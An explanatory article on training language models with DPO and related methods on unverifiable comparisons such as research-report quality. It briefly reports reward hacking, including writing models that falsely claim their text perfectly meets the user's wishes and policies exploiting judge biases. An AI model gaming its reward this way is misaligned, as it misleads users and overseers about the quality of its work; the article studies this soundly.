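# Training language models on pairwise judgements that cannot be verified: DPO and the case of report quality

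## What does it mean that report quality is pairwise and not verifiable?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs. In each pair, a person or another model has picked the better output, and training raises its probability relative to the worse one. Other methods reward a model when its output passes a test, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. Those methods are poorly suited to research reports, in which a model gathers evidence on an open question and draws a conclusion. Readers can say which of two reports they prefer, but no test can show that they chose correctly.

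### How developers train a language model

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This is different from following a user's instructions, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out. The paper used three steps to make OpenAI's GPT-3 better at following instructions.

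First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the model learned to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is again next-token training, but on prompts paired with good responses. Next, the model wrote several answers to one prompt, contractors ranked them, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from preference data to give any output a numerical score. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result is striking, but it was measured mainly by the same kind of judgement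 that was used in the training.

The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, often of the policy before the current training stage, used to measure how far the policy has moved. A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.

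DPO uses the same preference pairs as RLHF but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that opens with the methods for language models, describes DPO as a kind of supervised classification in which the loss falls as the policy's preference for the chosen output over the rejected one grows relative to the reference model's.

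When a task has a right answer, a developer can train a model without preferences. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks an output against something other than a judge's opinion, such as a known answer or a test suite. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier. The policy receives a reward for each output the verifier accepts. Many such systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and receive 1 while the wrong ones receive 0, the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. The same calculation works on scores from a reward model.

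Developers often run these methods one after another. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the openly documented Olmo 3 models, gives the order for the instruction-following version as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

The methods also differ in where the outputs come from. *Offline* training uses outputs generated beforehand. *Online* training uses outputs the current policy has just generated, and *semi-online* training uses outputs from a copy of the policy that the developer updates at intervals. DPO on a fixed collection of pairs is offline, and GRPO as described above is online.

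### Form and grounding

Feedback is pairwise if it compares two outputs instead of scoring one, and verifiable if something outside the judge's opinion could show it to be wrong. Both scores and comparisons occur in verifiable and unverifiable forms. Writers on training nevertheless often treat "pairwise" and "verifiable" as opposites. Wu and colleagues present RLVR as replacing pairwise human preferences with checks that a program can run, and *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) names reliance on relative preferences as a typical feature of tasks that are hard to verify.

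| | A check exists | No check exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Score for one output** | A unit test that a program passes or fails | A rating of an essay from 1 to 10 |
| **Comparison of two outputs** | A proof checker's ranking of two proofs | A choice between two research reports |

The choice between two reports is an *unverifiable comparison*, a judgement that one output is better than another with no independent test of whether the judgement is right. Code and formal proofs do have such tests. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one, and a proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules. Ranking a valid proof above a broken one gives a preference pair that DPO can use like any other, with a label as reliable as the checker. An essay rating of 7 rests only on the rater's opinion, even though a rating looks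 more like a measurement than a choice does.

Pairwise judgements are easy to convert into scores, but the scores still rest on people's preferences. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge creative writing. The model reads two texts, writes a critique and gives each text a score between 0 and 10, and the training procedure then turns the two scores back into a win or a loss. Jia and colleagues say that this transforms subjective assessments into "reliable verifiable rewards". However, their procedure verifies only whether the judge's scores agree with preferences that people had recorded earlier. If those people were wrong about which story was better, the procedure rewards the judge for making the same mistake.

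The same caution applies to two other common tools. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria; a judge assesses each one separately, and a formula combines the results into one score. An LLM judge changes the source of the opinion and a rubric splits the opinion into parts, but neither makes it better grounded, except on criteria that somebody could check anyway.

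Verifiability also comes in degrees. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, requires a program that is almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions, which rules out requests such as making a game more fun. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Some parts of a report meet most of these conditions, and others meet none.

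### Two reports on one question

Suppose that somebody asks two models whether free buses reduced car traffic in Eastmere. The town, its neighbour and all the figures are invented.

> **Report A.** Eastmere abolished bus fares on 1 March 2022. Passengers made 4.0 million trips in 2021 and 5.2 million in 2023, a rise of 30 per cent (Eastmere Transport Office, annual report for 2023). Car traffic on the ring road fell by 4 per cent over the same two years. Free buses took cars off the road, and other towns should follow.

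> **Report B.** Eastmere abolished bus fares on 1 March 2022. Passengers made 4.0 million trips in 2021 and 5.2 million in 2023, a rise of 23 per cent (Eastmere Transport Office, annual report for 2023). Car traffic on the ring road fell by 4 per cent, but it also fell by 3 per cent in neighbouring Westmere, which kept its fares. Free buses probably had little effect on car traffic.

A program with access to the sources could check much of this. It could look up the date in the council's records, confirm that the annual report exists and contains both trip figures, and recalculate the percentage increase. Report B fails the last check, because a rise from 4.0 to 5.2 million is 30 per cent, and its figure of 23 per cent comes from dividing by the later number. If only these checks counted, Report A would be the better report.

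Many careful readers would still choose Report B. The question was about cars, and Report B compares the change in traffic with that in Westmere, a neighbouring town that changed nothing, which leaves perhaps one percentage point for the buses to explain. Report A infers a cause from the fall in traffic alone. But readers could disagree about how much the comparison should count against a botched percentage, whether one neighbouring town is enough or a serious report should have looked for ten, and whether a report about cars needs the bus figures at all. These are matters of emphasis, of depth and of whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and any procedure for settling them eventually relies on somebody's opinion.

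Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made roughly this division when they collected preferences over machine-written reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Human reviewers and an LLM-based checker first removed reports with evident factual errors, disordered citations or shallow compilation. Experts then compared the two best remaining reports for each question on usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. The first stage involves some opinion, since no program can define "shallow", so the division is less clear in practice than in the Eastmere example.

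### Why some judgements have no check

Tasks can be hard to verify for several different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens the usual split between easy and hard to verify tasks to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Three reasons matter most for reports.

Sometimes no fact settles the question. If two reports contain the same evidence and one ends on a firm recommendation while the other ends on a cautious estimate, readers may differ and none of them need be mistaken. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this a mathematical form. He defines a task's reliability ceiling, R\*, as the share of the uncertainty about the target output that the prompt resolves. The remainder splits in two:

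1 − R\* = δ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>u</sub>

Here δ<sub>r</sub> is the part that more context would remove, and δ<sub>u</sub> is the part that no context can remove, because the right output depends on taste or circumstances with no fixed value. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a δ<sub>u</sub> above zero. The split is useful because some of what looks like a difference in taste is due to missing context. For example, once we add to the prompt that Eastmere's neighbours must vote on fares next week, whether to give a firm recommendation is no longer only a matter of style.

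In other cases a fact exists but takes too much work to establish. Free buses either did or did not reduce traffic in Eastmere, and a researcher with counts from many similar towns over several years could make a fair estimate, but nobody will do that to label one preference pair. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Majumdar would call such a task "ideally verifiable" because more information could in principle settle it, so his "unverifiable" is narrower than the word's use for comparisons of reports. For these questions, unlike matters of taste, a developer could pay to establish the truth for a small sample and see how often the judges had picked the report that got it right.

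The third reason is that the judge may lack the competence to see an answer that others could see. Report A's weakness is plain to anybody who has learned to ask what would have happened without the scheme. A reader who has not may confidently choose Report A because its arithmetic is correct. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes this point about health advice and analyses of geopolitical crises, which non-specialists cannot reliably assess. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates tasks that lack clear criteria but that people judge well, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It places much of research in the second group. Adding more judges helps little when they all share the flaw, and even experts can share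 one. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without evidence for it.

Errors of this last kind are the most dangerous to train on, because a policy can learn to produce them. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy gains reward through errors or gaps in the reward instead of by doing the task better. Jia and colleagues describe writing models that append long explanations of how perfectly a text meets the user's wishes when it doesn't meet them. To detect reward hacking, researchers often estimate true quality with a *gold judge*, a stronger evaluator that they keep out of training. For reports, the gold judge also relies on the subjective judgement of a person or model, and it can be wrong too.

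### What a comparison gives and what it leaves out

When the quality of reports can't be verified, a developer can ask people to score them or to compare them. The case for comparisons is that people find them easier. To give a report 7 out of 10, a reader needs a standard for what a 7 is and has to apply it consistently from the first report to the fiftieth. A reader choosing between two reports doesn't need that standard, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for dialogues. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone similarly observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one.

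*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on legal work. A model wrote memos, drafts and analyses at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers assessed them. Scoring one document against a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, while comparing two took 1.92, and the comparisons matched the intended order more often than the scores did. Part of that improvement may come from lawyers using length as a shortcut, since the better documents tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. Length can be a sign of thoroughness in a legal analysis, so this estimate does not separate bias from good judgement.

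Comparisons are easy to make, but they don't show how good either report is. The usual formula for fitting a reward model to comparisons sets the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B at σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Scores of 9 and 8 give 73 per cent, and so do scores of 2 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so comparisons alone cannot fix the point on the scale at which a report becomes good. A single label carries even less information, because it doesn't record how much better the chosen report was, or why. A judge who picks Report B over Report A for its use of Westmere produces the same label as one who prefers cautious endings. The label also stays the same if both reports cite documents that do not exist, so the filtering that Lv and colleagues did before their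 experts compared any reports matters as much as the comparisons.

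## Does DPO require preferences that can be verified?

DPO does not require preferences that can be verified. It needs a label recording which of two outputs was preferred, and its mathematics works the same way whether or not that output was actually better. The derivation does assume that judges choose as if every output had one hidden score, and judgements of reports can violate that assumption in several ways.

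### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as RLHF. Write x for the prompt, y for an output, π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to that output, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. Suppose that a reward r(x, y) measures how much the judges like each output. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

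average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

over the outputs that the policy writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over those same outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The number β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) · e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup> / Z(x)

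The best policy, π\*, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the sum of these products, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy does better, because the goal can be rewritten as −β KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and the KL term reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π\*. For example, if the reference model writes just two reports, equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy at β = 1 writes the one with reward 1 73 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

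Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by rearranging the solution so that the reward becomes a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The DPO derivation then links rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, σ(R(A) − R(B)), the usual formula for fitting a reward model to comparisons. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. With a single rated output, the term would remain, so the derivation needs pairs.

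Call the chosen output y<sub>w</sub> (the winner) and the rejected one y<sub>l</sub> (the loser). DPO looks for the policy under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log(π(y<sub>w</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>|x)) − β log(π(y<sub>l</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>|x))

The margin m measures how much further the policy has moved from the reference model towards the chosen output than towards the rejected one. The loss depends only on this margin, so it can fall even while the chosen output becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected output falls by a larger factor.

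Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen output and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−m). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so m is 0 and σ(−m) is one half. σ(−m) is about 0.95 at m = −3 and about 0.05 at m = 3, so pairs that already fit their labels have little effect on training. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model could end up repeating one word over and over. With the weighting, though, if a judge mislabels a pair and the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the better output, m is negative and the mistaken label gets nearly the full weight.

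### What the loss takes as input

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published for the DPO loss takes the log-probabilities of the outputs under the policy and the reference model, the positions of the preferred and dispreferred outputs, and β. It has no input for evidence that a label is right. If every label in the dataset were reversed, the code would still run and would train the policy to write what the judges disliked.

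The paper uses "ground-truth reward" to mean the hidden score behind the judges' choices. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) is more explicit, defining the preference for one output over another as the probability that a randomly picked person would choose the first. On this definition, DPO estimates a fact about people. A developer could check that fact by asking more people, but their answers would not show whether the preference is right.

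### What an 80 per cent majority does to the policy

Suppose that 80 per cent of judges prefer Report A on Eastmere's free buses to Report B. The odds that a judge picks A are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The loss for this pair, averaged over all the judges, is lowest when σ(m) is 0.8 for A over B, which means that m equals log 4. Solving for the policy gives

new odds of A over B = reference odds × 4<sup>1/β</sup>

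At β = 1 the factor is 4. A policy that was initially equally likely to write either report would then write A four times as often as B, which matches the split among the judges. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the factor is 4<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.05 million, and the policy would almost never write Report B. For summaries they used β = 0.5, which gives a factor of 16. The judgements are the same in all three cases, so the developer's choice of β determines whether the policy still writes the report that the minority preferred.

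For a long text, a factor of a million requires only a small change per token. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a policy can produce that factor by making each token of a thousand-token Report A about 1.4 per cent more likely. Training also usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum, though the loss pushes the policy towards it throughout training.

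### Unanimous labels and identity preference optimisation

The factor grows quickly with the size of the majority. If 95 per cent of judges prefer Report A, the odds are 19, and at β = 0.1 the factor is about 6 trillion. If all of them do, the odds are infinite and no finite margin minimises the loss, because a larger margin always lowers it further. In the limit the policy never writes Report B, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty fails to keep the policy close to the reference model.

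A pair with only one label is always unanimous. Even if five people judge each pair and the true preference for Report A is 80 per cent, all five will pick it about a third of the time. Azar and colleagues argue that overfitting can therefore be a serious problem for DPO. They think RLHF suffers less from it because, in practice, its reward model does not fit the labels perfectly and so never assigns the infinite scores that a perfect fit to unanimous labels would require. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also argues that doing without a learned reward model, which was DPO's main attraction, removes a limit on overfitting.

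Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the quantity that DPO and RLHF both maximise under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)). It has no upper limit. Going from a 98 to a 99 per cent chance of winning adds about as much as going from 50 to 67 per cent. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability p itself, again minus a KL penalty, whose weight they call τ. For each labelled pair, the loss is

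(h − 1/(2τ))<sup>2</sup>

where h is the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has changed the reference model's odds of the chosen output over the rejected one. DPO rewards ever larger changes in the odds, while IPO sets a target and penalises overshooting. If a share p of judges prefers Report A, the conflicting labels average out to h = (p − ½)/τ. The table shows the factor by which each method's optimum multiplies the reference odds of A over B.

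| Judges who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.05 million | 1.35 | 20 |
| 95% | 19 | 6 trillion | 1.57 | 90 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 1.65 | 148 |

β and τ weigh the penalty against different quantities, so the sizes of the numbers are not directly comparable between the methods. The important result is in the bottom row, where τ still restrains the policy when the judges all agree.

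Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems. In one, a policy chose among three options, and the data contained one comparison of each pair. Option a beat b and c, and b beat c. DPO ended up always choosing a, at every strength of the penalty they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as the penalty grew. In another, DPO drove the probability of an option that had never won to zero. This second result is worrying for reports because if every report in a dataset appears in just one pair, half of them have never won. But in a language model, unlike in a table of three probabilities, a change that makes one report less likely also affects thousands of similar texts. The toy problems therefore show the direction in which the loss pushes a model, but can't be used to predict how far a real model would move.

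IPO has weaknesses too. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that it sets the same target for every labelled pair, whether the two outputs were nearly equal or one was far better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that even a perfect IPO fit can leave the rejected output more likely than the chosen one, if the reference model favoured the rejected output strongly enough. At τ = 0.1, it would have to favour that output by a factor of more than 148. A gap that large is not unusual between two long reports, because small differences multiply over thousands of tokens.

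### Noise and bias

IPO limits how strongly a policy responds to its labels, but it doesn't correct them when they are wrong. The effect of wrong labels depends heavily on the kind of error.

Suppose first that judges sometimes click on the wrong report by accident. If this happens at random on 10 per cent of pairs, a true preference of 80 per cent becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent, and the estimate settles there as labels are added. Report A still wins, because random slips can change the winner only if they affect more than half of the labels. At β = 0.1 the optimal factor drops from about a million to about 35,000, so the noise makes the policy favour report A less strongly than it should. In practice, the averaging happens mostly across pairs, so a policy trained on thousands of comparisons can learn that judges tend to prefer reports with a comparison group, even if many individual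 labels are accidents.

Now suppose that no reader makes a random error, but 70 per cent overlook Report A's lack of a comparison town and choose it for its correct arithmetic. With ten labels, there is about a 5 per cent chance that a majority picks Report B, the better report. With a thousand, that chance is negligible, so adding labels makes the majority more likely to favour the worse report.

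The equations show why this matters. Let q be the part of a judge's score that reflects quality and b the part that reflects a shared bias, such as a liking for confident endings. DPO fits their sum, and the optimal policy becomes

π\*(y|x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) · e<sup>q/β</sup> · e<sup>b/β</sup>

where ∝ means "proportional to". A point of bias raises the probability of a report exactly as much as a point of quality. If confident endings are easier to produce than good evidence, training may deliver mostly confident endings, which is one way that reward hacking begins.

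An evaluation by Rafailov and colleagues shows how easily such a bias enters. They had GPT-4 compare summaries from a model trained with DPO against summaries from one trained with PPO. When they asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, it chose the DPO summary 47 per cent of the time. When they also asked for concision, it chose the DPO summary 54 per cent of the time, and human judges did so 58 per cent of the time. The researchers had noticed that, with the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used GPT-4 here for evaluation, not training, but a developer who labelled training pairs with the simpler prompt would have built that bias into the labels, and adding more labels made the same way would not have removed it.

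Some methods make training less sensitive to the particular labels collected. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) replaces the raw labels with scores from a family of reward models and reports that this makes the policy more robust when the distribution of the annotations shifts. This could help if the reward models disagree where the labels are unreliable. But if the annotators share a bias, all the reward models can learn it.

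### Readers with different tastes

DPO also assumes that one score per report can describe every reader's choices. An 80 per cent preference for Report A could mean that four readers in five firmly prefer it and the fifth firmly prefers Report B, or that every reader wavers and picks A four times out of five. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the first a developer might do better to train two policies or to specify the intended reader in the prompt.

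Even when readers broadly agree on the order, giving each report a single score means that the preference rates for two pairs determine the rate for the third. If 60 per cent prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5) and predicts that 78 per cent prefer A to C. The actual share may differ.

The pattern breaks completely when preferences form a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it a decisive disadvantage of score-based models that they rule cycles out. A cycle does not require any reader to be confused. Suppose that three equally large groups read three reports:

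| Readers who care most about | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Two thirds of these readers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset contains each comparison equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the three reports equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. DPO's optimum is then the reference model, just as it would be if the readers had no preferences.

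If the dataset leaves out the comparison between A and C, the result is worse. The model fits the other two comparisons perfectly, multiplies their odds, and predicts that 80 per cent of readers prefer A to C, when two thirds actually prefer C. So when preferences are cyclic, the scores depend on which pairs the dataset includes as well as on what readers think.

Moving from DPO to RLHF does not solve this. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever some set of finite scores fits the data best, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. The problem comes from the scores, which both methods use. It is hard to say how much this matters for reports without knowing how often real readers' preferences form cycles, but readers could plausibly fall into groups that weigh depth, clarity and brevity differently.

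### Nash learning and win rates

One reply is to do without scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a *preference model* that reads two outputs together and estimates the probability that a person would prefer one to the other, so it can represent cycles. It then treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to write outputs that are preferred to the other's, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose outputs are preferred to any rival's at least half of the time. In the cycle above, ignoring the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy writes each report a third of the time.

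Munos and colleagues use a similar example with three types of reader to show that this answer is also more stable. If one type becomes slightly rarer than the others, a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry score switches to producing a single output, and if that type becomes slightly more common, the policy switches to a different one. The proportions in the equilibrium change only slightly. Munos and colleagues regard the equilibrium as better aligned with the diversity of human preferences, which seems right for matters of style. It is less attractive when the reports disagree about the facts, because a town council that asks whether free buses reduce traffic could get a different answer each time it asks.

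Their algorithm, Nash-MD, works in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates one output and an opponent generates another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The preference model estimates which output would be preferred, and the policy shifts towards outputs that beat the opponent's. Munos and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium, but their proof covers only policies stored as a table with a separate probability for each output, and language models are not stored this way.

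They also tested a language-model version on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best policy beat one trained with RLHF in about 60 per cent of comparisons, while a policy trained only to beat the original fine-tuned model won about 15 per cent against the same RLHF policy. They say these results do not show that Nash learning is better, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for a more realistic kind of policy trained against itself, a procedure equivalent to running IPO online. It also finds a possible source of instability and adds a correction for it.

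Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which measures of a policy can be supported by preference data. They require a measure to respect both the judges' choices and how often the policy writes each output. They prove that the only measures that qualify are the *win rate* against some fixed set of competing outputs and versions of it that count wins on a different scale. The accuracy with which a policy ranks the pairs in a dataset does not qualify, because it can depend on texts that the policy would almost never write. Average reward is equivalent to a kind of win rate if Bradley–Terry holds, but otherwise need not be.

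A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath found that optimising the win rate directly underperforms in practice, at least on the 2.8-billion-parameter model they tested. The win rate is also only as reliable a measure of quality as the judges who decide the wins. If most of them choose the report with the better arithmetic over the one with the better argument, both the Nash equilibrium and the policy with the highest win rate will favour arithmetic.

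### What a verifier would add

Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO can learn from preferences that cannot be verified, but that its results are then harder to measure. In one experiment, they trained a model to write positive film reviews. They labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier and treated its scores as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the reference model. In another, they applied the same loss to human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. With no true reward to measure, they asked GPT-4 to judge the results, then asked volunteers whether GPT-4 was a fair judge. When comparing DPO and PPO summaries, the volunteers agreed with one another only 65 per cent of the time.

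Developers can therefore use DPO on comparisons of reports that nobody can verify. DPO fits the model to the judges' preferences, and they have to find out by other means whether those preferences reflect the quality of the reports.

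## Where is the boundary between preference training and verifier-driven reinforcement learning?

Developers usually use DPO for matters of taste and reinforcement learning for answers that a program can check. This is a convention, because either algorithm can use either kind of feedback. When researchers at Meta ran DPO and GRPO on both kinds of task, the two performed about equally well, and the choice of algorithm mattered less than whether the policy was learning from its own recent outputs. A firmer boundary is how long a developer can train against each kind of feedback before the policy starts to exploit it, and this has influenced the order of stages in at least one well-known pipeline.

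### Swapping the feedback

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states the convention that RLHF and DPO capture "nuanced human preferences", while RLVR enforces "objective logical correctness". But a developer can easily use DPO on maths by pairing an answer that a verifier accepts with one that it rejects. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several projects, including Light-R1 and DPO-VP, that used preference optimisation to train reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer). A developer can also use GRPO to train a model on matters of taste, using scores from a reward model.

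The two algorithms also change the policy in similar ways. Suppose that GRPO samples two answers, one right and one wrong, and scores them +1 and −1. Leaving aside corrections for length, it then moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇log π(right answer) − ∇log π(wrong answer)

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. If DPO starts from the reference model and trains on the same pair, its first step has exactly the same direction and is β/2 times as large. The two algorithms differ more as training goes on. DPO gives less weight to a pair once the policy has learned to separate the two outputs, while GRPO gives the full ±1 to every new pair of right and wrong answers. GRPO can also learn from eight answers at once, where DPO normally uses two. But if the policy gets every answer right, or every answer wrong, neither learns anything, because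 DPO has no pair to train on and all of GRPO's scores are zero.

### Old outputs and fresh ones

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on both kinds of task. For maths, they used problems with known answers from the NuminaMath collection, and a program checked the model's final answer against the known one, treating equivalent forms such as ½ and 0.5 as the same. For chat, they used prompts from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored each answer. GRPO used the scores directly. DPO paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for chat, and a random correct answer with a random incorrect one for maths.

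They compared offline DPO, semi-online DPO, online DPO and online GRPO. In the semi-online runs, the model that writes the training outputs received the policy's latest parameters every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

The table gives the main results. The Math500 scores are percentages of problems solved by models trained on maths, and the other two columns are for models trained on chat. In both chat tests, an LLM judge (GPT-4o) compares the model's answers with another model's. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for answer length.

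| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Going from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500 and 23.4 on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 and 3.7 points on the same benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct maths answer with every incorrect one, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, but neither made a substantial difference. On maths, the outputs did not have to be very recent, since updating the generating model every 100 steps gave 58.9 per cent. On chat, the same interval made training too unstable.

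Fresh outputs probably help because they contain the habits the policy has picked up during training. Suppose a policy learns to end every report with a bold recommendation. If the stored pairs come from a model that seldom did this, they may include no pair in which such an ending was rejected, so offline DPO has little to correct the habit with. Fresh outputs will include such endings, and a judge that prefers reports without them can mark them down.

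However, the experiment probably overstates the benefit of online training on chat. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts, 32 at a time, for up to 1,500 steps, so a full run went through the prompts nearly 50 times. Online runs generated new answers on each pass, while offline runs reused the old ones, so the online policy learned from many more outputs, and more recent ones. On maths, where the researchers had over 250,000 problems and less need to repeat any, the gap between offline and online training was much smaller.

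The chat scores also depend heavily on the judge. An older version of GPT-4 gave online DPO a win rate of 83.1 on AlpacaEval, 20 points more than GPT-4o gave the same model. On Arena-Hard, the older judge scored online DPO above GRPO, 60.1 to 55.0, but GPT-4o scored GRPO higher. Both judges scored the online methods well above offline DPO, so that finding looks fairly solid, but neither online DPO nor GRPO has a clear lead over the other. These results are for a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the error estimates come from sampling many answers, not from repeating the training.

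The reward model also had a bias towards long answers, and the policy's chat answers grew longer during online training, so the researchers used a length-corrected score to choose which version of each model to keep. On maths, a verifier could check whether answers were correct, but in some runs the policy still learned to make its answers too short. The starting model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, and when the researchers kept the reference model fixed, online DPO could collapse into writing extremely short answers that scored worse.

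For reports, the main obstacle to online training is the time needed to label outputs, because every new output needs a new judgement. A reward model or a verifier can judge outputs continuously, but the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study needed about two minutes to compare one pair of documents. This probably explains much of the convention, since people can label a set of pairs once for offline DPO, while a program can judge outputs as the policy writes them during reinforcement learning.

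### A case for keeping the usual pairing

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, found some support for matching the algorithm to the feedback. They studied instructions that combine soft constraints, such as writing in an encouraging tone, with hard constraints, such as producing valid JSON, a data format that a program can check. Their method first trains on the soft constraints with a version of DPO that compares one chosen answer with three rejected ones. It then trains on the hard constraints with GRPO and a verifier.

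They compared this with methods that treated all the constraints together, using the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, DPO on all the constraints satisfied 79.1 per cent of prompts, RLVR satisfied 81.6 per cent, and the two in sequence satisfied 84.5 per cent. Separating the constraints by type raised this to 87.0 per cent. But the separated method scored 85.0 per cent when it used one rejected answer per prompt instead of three, so the extra rejected answers may account for part of its lead.

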